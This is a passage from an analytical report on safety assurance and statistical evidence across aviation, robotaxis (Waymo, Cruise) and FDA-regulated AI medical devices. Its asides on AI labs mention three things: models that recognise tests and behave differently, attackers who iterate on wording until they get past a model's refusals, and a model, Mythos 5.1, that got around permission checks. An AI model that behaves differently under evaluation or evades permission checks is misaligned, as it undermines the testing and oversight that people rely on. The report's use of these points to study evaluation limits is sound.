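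The claim of innocuity thus depends on a complete list of failure conditions. The team concedes that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems and that its own list is only a sample. The team also assumes that someone will separately verify the software that prepares the images and the flight management system that compares the answers, and that customers, engineers and regulators will agree on the foreseeable conditions. It specifies what a company must show but not how to show it, and did not gather the evidence needed for the runway system.

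An earlier case suggests that this evidence may be hard to get. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, describes a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. Its assessors established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because of doubts about whether the data were representative. Daw and Holloway see this as a strength of the method, since it exposed the gap. That seems fair, but the method must also be sufficient when it finds no gaps, and Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are enough.

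How much evidence a company needs is also unsettled. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence that a learned component requires, but leaves open how much would be enough at each level of criticality. The GE team lists as an open question how to assign a failure probability to a network, as engineers do for an ordinary sensor. At level A, that probability would have to be extremely small.

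### Where one in a billion comes from

A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that this means nobody expects the failure to happen in the entire service life of all aircraft of a type. The usual limit of one failure in a billion flight hours comes from accident statistics.

In the 1970s, there were roughly four accidents per million flight hours worldwide, and regulators attributed about a tenth of them to aircraft systems, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. The goal was to have less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness repeats the assumption that a large aircraft might have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the limit equally among them gives each condition a limit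 of one in a billion hours.

The target is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure covers a single system, and each aircraft carries many.

### What a clean test record can prove

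Suppose engineers run a system through *n* trials and see no failures. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers can reject any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The borderline value, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. They can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, but only if the trials are independent and representative of real use.

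The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. To show a rate of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. The fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example would fly roughly 100 million hours in its 30 years, so the test would need as many hours as 30 such fleets would fly.

The evidence for the runway network falls far short of this. The simulator took one image per second, so the 26,396 test images amount to a little over seven hours on the runway. Even if the network had been accurate on every image, the bound on its failure rate would be about one in 8,800 images. The actual bound would be weaker, because images of the same runway taken a second apart are hardly independent trials.

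In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system to see one failure. If the system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, ten copies running day and night would take about 114,000 years on average to produce a failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They added that companies could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such a system.

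Fixing the faults that testing finds doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

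A fix can introduce a new fault, so a cautious engineer restarts the count of failure-free hours after each fix. There is more reason to do this with a neural network, because retraining can change every weight at once.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give only even odds that it will survive another 1,000. Anyone who believes that it will last a million hours must have got most of that belief from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how the system works.

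### How aviation manages without the number

Aviation has dealt with this problem by excluding software faults from the one-in-a-billion target for airliners, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. Regulators rely on DO-178C and its predecessors for software instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this replaces a requirement nobody can prove is met with a method that doesn't prove it either.

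The method nonetheless has a good record, but it depends heavily on tracing code to requirements, which doesn't work for a neural network. A level A network would therefore have neither a tested failure rate nor the usual substitute for one. This is why the GE team has to rely so heavily on its list of failure conditions and on having three networks.

Later work has softened the argument about testing but has not overturned it. Twenty years on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but as the number of trials grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also explained that the limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can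 collect about it, correcting readers who had credited them with a fixed limit.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. It concludes that standards are therefore unlikely to require this, and that a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

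One way to make the number testable is to require less reliability from the software. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers state its reliability per demand. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, which is a feasible test. Separate safety equipment then has to provide the rest of the protection. A runway system might qualify for a similar allowance if it took over only when both pilots were incapacitated, but not if it steered after every landing.

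### Why three networks are not three times the evidence

Redundancy may also make the system more reliable. With two-out-of-three voting, the system fails only when at least two networks fail together. If each network has a probability *p* of 1 in 1,000 of failing on a given landing, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same landing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3 in a million.

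Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of each network's failures occur in all three networks at once. That happens on 0.05 × 0.001 of landings, or 5 in 100,000, and voting can't help because all three networks are wrong. The system is then nearly 18 times as likely to fail as in the first calculation. At this failure rate, shared failures cause most system failures once they make up more than about 0.3% of each network's failures.

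Engineers can't rule out such a small overlap by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate is once in ten million hours, joint failures are about a thousand times more frequent, but a 100-year test would most likely show none.

Where failures are frequent enough to count, experiments have found that different versions of a program fail on some of the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe a well-known experiment in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 separately written versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini conclude from this and similar experiments that using separate versions improves reliability,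 but by much less than the simple formula implies.

They also explain why even programs with no mistake in common will tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. The runway network's results suggest that darkness could make inputs harder in this way. Suppose one landing in ten takes place at night, and each network fails on 0.82% of night landings but only 0.02% of day landings. Each still fails once in 1,000 landings overall. Even if the networks fail independently within the day and within the night, two or more will fail together on about 2 landings in 100,000, nearly all of them at night. That is about seven times the first estimate.

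The FAA's existing ban on catastrophic single failures also covers any set of failures that the maker can't show to be independent. If three networks with similar designs and training data all failed while looking at the same dark runway, that might therefore count as a single failure. A sensor that doesn't need light would be a better addition than a fourth camera, and the GE design allows the flight management system to use other sensors.

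The maker could also monitor the network in flight and have a backup ready. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another report of FAA-sponsored research, examines this approach, known as run-time assurance. It too calls for better ways to manage the uncertainty in such models.

### A thousand clean trials in a lab

The 3/*n* bound also applies to a frontier lab's evaluation. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. At best, they can be 95% confident that it would comply with no more than 0.3% of such requests. At that rate, a million requests would produce 3,000 harmful answers.

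To bring the bound down to one in a million, the lab would need three million clean trials. It could run these far more cheaply than an aircraft maker could fly three million hours. But at that scale, a program would have to mark the answers. If the program misses some kinds of harmful answer, a clean record is no evidence about those kinds, however long the test. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same doubt about simulators.

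The prompts also have to be independent and representative. If 1,000 prompts are 50 requests worded 20 ways each, and the model tends to treat all wordings of a request alike, the lab has closer to 50 trials and the bound is about 6%. Real users will also write in languages and situations that the testers did not think of. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to the other. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes the prompts unrepresentative in a way that camera images are not.

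Attackers weaken the evidence further. If a model complies with one dangerous request in 1,000 at random, someone who sends 1,000 requests without adapting them has about a 63% chance of at least one success. A real attacker does better by studying each refusal and changing the wording. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it and share it, and it might succeed nearly every time even though the model's average failure rate on the lab's prompts is close to zero.

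More random trials don't solve this, because the attacker chooses the inputs and the bound covers only inputs that arrive by chance. Skilled testers who adapt their attacks as a real attacker would provide more relevant evidence. They can report how much effort it took to break the safeguards, or that they failed within a certain time, but neither result gives a failure rate. Aviation is little help here because its safety calculations leave out sabotage.

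One advantage labs have over aircraft makers is the volume of use. Anthropic could estimate how often Mythos 5.1 got around permission checks because it monitored so many completions. Such figures cover only the failures that monitors can detect, and figures from public use are available only after release. Littlewood and Strigini accept that society may sometimes let a system into service with a less demanding target at first. They consider this a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and think nobody should stretch the technical evidence to disguise that.

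## Driverless cars: assurance on open roads

Robotaxis went into service before anyone could show statistically that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now runs them in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its system is Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, meaning it does all the driving within its operational design domain without needing a person to take over.

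Engineers cannot list in advance every situation a robotaxi may encounter, such as a mattress in the road, a funeral procession or a police officer waving it through a red light. The makers of an aircraft brake controller, by contrast, can describe the runways it will be used on.

### Standards for an open road

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a robotaxi failing to brake for a pedestrian because a camera cable has come loose. The developer, who also chooses the design, must find such hazards and rate each by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The ratings determine a grade of rigour from A to D. At grade D, the strictest, random hardware failures should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. The rating for avoiding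 harm assumes that a person can react, so it fits a driverless car badly. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's account of its own method, points out that this rating doesn't yet count the car's own ability to avoid harm.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, every part may work while low sun hides a pedestrian in a dark coat from the camera. The developer must look for conditions that trigger such hazards, decide what level of risk is acceptable and set a measurable target, such as a number of test miles, to show that the system meets that level. The developer must also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. The standard doesn't set the acceptable level of risk or define when the search can stop.

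UL 4600, from the US standards body UL, requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance. The standard lists many topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It also requires indicators that would reveal, once the cars are in service, that a claim in the safety case was wrong. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test, so the developer decides what to argue and what evidence to use.

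ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two ISO standards to vehicle components that use AI. The developer has to write safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data from collection onwards, analyse how its errors could cause harm, and monitor it after release. The developer chooses the methods and numerical limits.

AMLAS is a University of York method for assuring a single machine-learned component, such as the network that detects pedestrians. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and installation in the vehicle. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and fit it into an argument template. This process is similar to EASA's learning assurance. AMLAS assumes that someone has already worked out what the vehicle needs from the component, and it doesn't specify how accurate the component must be.

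None of the five documents sets an overall level of safety for a driverless car. Companies don't seem to have agreed on one either. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies that test such systems, found that release depends on requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold.

A developer can make a driverless system easier to assure by limiting the conditions in which it operates. BMW's first "eyes-off" system drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). A city taxi service can't limit its conditions nearly as much.

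### Waymo's safety case and readiness review

Waymo has published the method behind its safety case but not the case itself. The case's main claim is that the taxi service poses no unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into those built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors; those from its driving, such as passing too close to a cyclist; and those from running a service, such as an intruder getting into a car. Safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, so Waymo's is written by people who did not develop the safety methods it examines.

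The method depends on engineers drawing up a sufficiently complete list of hazards, which was also the weak point of GE's argument for its runway system. But Waymo lists types of hazard and conflict rather than individual street scenes. It also tracks how quickly its engineers find new scenarios that could cause serious injury. If the engineers keep finding such scenarios at a steady rate, many more probably remain.

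*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves a software release. For one, engineers test the software in conflicts started by other road users and compare it with a model of a sober, attentive human driver. For another, they predict crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compare the predictions with an adjusted human rate. They base the predictions on real crashes and near misses, and on simulations of how those events might have gone. Other criteria cover traffic law, cars that stop and block the road, cybersecurity, unresolved bugs, and whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and checks.

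Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the review but doesn't publish the targets, and it has no formula for combining the results. The person responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. One bad result seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked releases. This process is closer to how Anthropic weighed its biology tests than to the checklist of objectives in DO-178C.

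The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage and divide the miles among cities. A cap limits the harm if the board misjudges the software. If a new version caused one serious crash per million miles, roughly five times the human rate where Waymo operates, a 100,000-mile cap would limit the expected number of serious crashes to 0.1.

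Everyone in this process works for Waymo. The outside check was an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read the policies for building and managing the safety case, interviewed staff, and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and an international standard for such cases. They also spent several days observing the staff who advise cars remotely. The audit is therefore evidence that Waymo builds its safety case in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that the case is correct or that a particular software release is safe.

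An earlier TÜV SÜD review did include driving. Its closed-course tests confirmed that the system could recognise instructions from officers, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet in November 2026, partly because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The tests may have been sound for the signals they included, but cars encounter many others on the street.

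### The crash comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, and raises the figure for injury crashes because about 32% of them are not reported to the police. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

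| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals with exact methods for counts of rare events. Its figures imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. An observed count of 3 is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be between 85% and 99%. Crashes with any injury are more common, about 183 compared with an expected 1,024, so the interval for their reduction is narrower, from 79% to 85%.

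These intervals account only for random variation, not for uncertainty about the benchmark, such as whether 32% is the right correction for these cities. Without any correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The comparison is feasible because human drivers crash fairly often. By the 3/*n* rule, 14 million miles without a serious crash would have been enough to show a rate below the human one of 0.21 per million. Deaths are much rarer, and Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched American drivers. Any death raises that figure. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

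A serious criticism of the method is that robotaxis often drive to their next passenger with nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of the driverless crashes in federal reports involved an empty vehicle. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, somebody was injured in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with a passenger. The figure for comparable human crashes was 66%. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

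This lowers the estimate but does not overturn it. If all of Waymo's crashes injured people as often as the crashes with a passenger in Jang's sample, its injury rate would rise to roughly 1.0 per million miles, still more than 70% below the benchmark. This check is rough because Jang's sample is small and includes other companies. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82% too.

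People also disagree about which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers this objection. It found that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than the newest human-driven cars. A group called Impact NYC concluded that Waymo had a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects that conclusion. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that one or two more could change such a comparison considerably.

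In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a defender of Waymo's safety data concedes that the data would be more credible if it came from someone else. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For crashes of all kinds, the result ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also thinks current data collection isn't good enough to monitor safety continuously, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

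The comparison has further limits for anyone deciding about the next release. It pools every software version Waymo has run, so it describes the fleet's past. It also excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, but some of the company's worst problems in 2026 occurred there.

### Recalls and type approval

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates only after vehicles are on sale, and makers must recall vehicles that have a safety defect. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update. Favarò and colleagues note that in 2021 Waymo proposed extending the same system, so that a developer would at first certify its own safety case.

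A recall doesn't guarantee that the problem is fixed. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA has since asked whether the fix worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said every car had the new software.

California requires permits for driverless cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict them quickly. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars entered an active construction closure and another apparently tried to get around police who were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*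 reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, but it was still developing the remedy for closed lanes when it filed, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Waymo emphasised that the construction-site incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, so a regulator relying only on crash counts would have missed them. The DMV responded to the hazard itself, much as an aviation authority would.

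In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. Makers must test their systems rigorously, submit their safety management to audits, monitor vehicles in service and record data, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). An approval authority can't test a vehicle in every street situation, so it has to rely heavily on the audits and monitoring.

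The UN forum operates under two agreements. Under one, countries approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Under the other, they agree on technical requirements that each then writes into its own law, so a country can keep self-certification. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the US helped to develop a regulation for automated driving under the second agreement, along with China, the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan. China is already preparing more detailed mandatory standards based on that regulation.

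### The Cruise collision

Neither system works well if a company leaves important facts out of its reports. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

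Cruise employees met regulators the next day, by which time the company knew about the dragging. The DMV later said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, while Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to play the video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody told the officials what they had missed. The firm did not find enough evidence to conclude that employees had set out to deceive regulators, but it criticised their judgement and their hostile attitude to officials. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

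On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

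Operators still write the descriptions of their own crashes, a weakness in the crash data that the episode exposed. Jang compared these descriptions with other fields in the same reports and found that in at least 18% of the airbag crashes examined, the description didn't mention that an airbag had deployed. The omissions may be innocent, and the other fields did record the airbags, but a researcher who relied on the descriptions would underestimate how serious the crashes were.

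### Could a lab release a model this way?

Under staged release, the public bears some of the risk while the company measures it. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes the objection that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by arguing that people die of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling. Staged release is at least workable for robotaxis, because people can count the harm, compare it with the rate for human drivers, confine it to certain places and withdraw the cars.

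A crash happens at a known time and place, the car's sensors record it, and the operator must report it. Harm from a general-purpose model is often harder to see. Someone may act on bad medical advice weeks after reading it, and neither they nor their doctor may connect the resulting harm to the advice. A criminal who uses a model to break into a company won't report that the model helped. A lab can count certain kinds of behaviour, as Anthropic did when it monitored how often Mythos 5.1 got around permission checks. Like a count of the red lights a car has run, this measures rule-breaking more than harm.

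A human baseline is possible for some narrow jobs. A hospital, for example, could compare a model's errors in reading referral letters with its staff's errors, and gradually use the model more if the results were good. But nobody knows how often people would have come to harm without a chatbot across all its uses. The baseline is least useful for the dangers that labs' capability thresholds address. Biological attacks that kill thousands are so rare that a trial release could not show an increase in them until one had already happened.

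Limits on where a car may drive resemble labs' limits on who may use a model, such as Anthropic's for Mythos. But a car restricted to Phoenix can't easily hurt someone in Boston, while a model's user in either city can apply an answer anywhere. A mileage cap reduces harm because one car can injure only a limited number of people. A cap on the number of requests gives much less protection if a single answer could contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

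A lab that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it faster than most carmakers can recall a car. But it can't recall a model whose weights it has published or a thief has copied, or take back dangerous instructions the model has already given. Updates are no more certain to work than Waymo's fix for school buses was. A model trained to refuse one form of a dangerous request may still answer another, so the lab has to test the updated model.

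## Medical devices: approving changes to a model in advance

Waymo's own Safety Board decides when its robotaxis get new software, but a company that sells a medical device in the United States has less freedom to change it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that later wants to make significant changes generally has to apply again.

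This works well for a hip implant but badly for a machine-learning model, which its maker could often improve by retraining on new patients' data. Aviation regulators deal with the problem by keeping networks frozen in service. The FDA lets makers get certain future changes approved along with the original device.

### What a change plan contains

The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The maker submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without another application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan, and the August 2025 version keeps the same three.

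The first part describes the changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker must state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same update or each hospital's copy will adapt to local patients. The FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves, but suggests that makers set firm limits on how far these devices can change.

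The second part is a protocol for how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and tell users about the update. The developers must have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device. The comparison with the original stops small losses from adding up. For example, if each update could lose up to 3 percentage points of accuracy and were compared only with the previous version, four updates that each lost 2 points would all pass, and the device would end up 8 percentage points less accurate than the original.

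The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of making them all.

If a maker departs from the plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can have it seized or seek an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

### Which changes need a new application

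A plan can cover better accuracy from retraining, new sources of the same kind of input, and better performance for a group of patients whom the device already serves. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA's guidance illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, including these four:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it starts |
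| Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for clinicians | Running on two more smartphones with adequate cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more types of X-ray machine | Finding collapsed lungs as well |

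In the last example, the software finds collapsed lungs as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes, but the maker has to apply again because the plan didn't include finding collapsed lungs. In the ventilator example, the FDA's advance approval no longer covers the change even though the maker planned it, because the maker tested it differently from how it had planned.

EU law has a similar rule. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in the first one. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the provider's definition of the change must be.

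### An illustrative example: two updates to an X-ray reader

The numbers in this example are invented. A company sells software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model on images from two new types of scanner. The locked test set, which the developers never see, contains 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs from the familiar scanners and 400 from the new ones. It also contains X-rays without a collapsed lung, to measure false alarms.

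The plan sets a minimum for sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs that the model detects. For each group of scanners, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 88%. With 400 images of collapsed lungs, the model must detect at least 365. Both updates below stay within a separate limit on false alarms.

| Version | Caught on familiar scanners | Caught on new scanners | Caught overall | Result |
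|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 368 of 400 (92%) | Not authorised | n/a | On sale |
| First update | 372 of 400 (93%) | 368 of 400 (92%) | 740 of 800 (92.5%) | Passes |
| Second update | 360 of 400 (90%) | 384 of 400 (96%) | 744 of 800 (93%) | Fails |

The second update catches more collapsed lungs overall than the first, but it does worse on the familiar scanners. The company must record the failure and leave the first update in service. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the computer that ran the test. It can't lower the floor without going back to the FDA.

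Repeatedly testing new versions on the same images would also make a pass weaker evidence. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 88% would have about a 1 in 40 chance of passing on one group of scanners by luck. If the company tried 20 such models and their results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. The FDA therefore asks makers how they will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse.

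A real update to Fibresolve went through a similar process. The software analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by the maker's staff, compared the second version with the first on the same 300 patients. The second version found 37 of the 83 cases, and the first found 34. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

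The plan required sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and allowed the new version to be up to 10 percentage points worse than the old one. That is a generous margin for software that finds only about four cases in ten. A plan can also cover large changes. Under this one, the maker added a second neural network and three new inputs (age, sex and lung capacity) without a new application, because the software still did the same job.

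### Few plans, and often little evidence behind the original device

Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The share may be growing, as the consultancy Innolitics found references to a plan in 12 of 86 authorisations, or 14%, in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 2026). Dabek and colleagues could not identify what holds makers back. One possible reason is that a maker must predict what changes it will want before it has sold the first version.

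A plan uses the original device as the baseline for each update, so it also matters how well the maker tested the original. Most AI devices reach the US market by a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require a clinical study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for about half of the 903 devices it examined. For a quarter of the devices, it found explicit statements that no such study had been done. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Far fewer devices have been tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

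*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for the 505 devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for the 218 without one and 7.2% for the 180 with no information on whether there was one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

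These results suggest that untested devices fail more often, but they don't show that testing would have prevented the recalls. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features, the clearest difference was between devices that combine software with hardware and software sold alone. The estimated risk for devices with no information on clinical studies was 1.39 times as high (range 0.84 to 3.52), so there may be no effect. Recalls are also an incomplete measure of failure. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so their figures leave out poor models that makers quietly repaired.

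### Devices that use large language models

On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc's software, which uses a language model to help patients manage their insulin, as Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) established from public records. On June 10, 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. UpDoc announced its clearance fifteen days later, for what it describes as the first medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

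IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* explains that the language model in UpDoc only talks to patients and records their blood glucose, meals and symptoms. A separate part of the software carries out dosing instructions that a physician has set. This keeps the model from making dosing decisions, which are the most likely to hurt someone, although it could still record a meal or a glucose reading wrongly.

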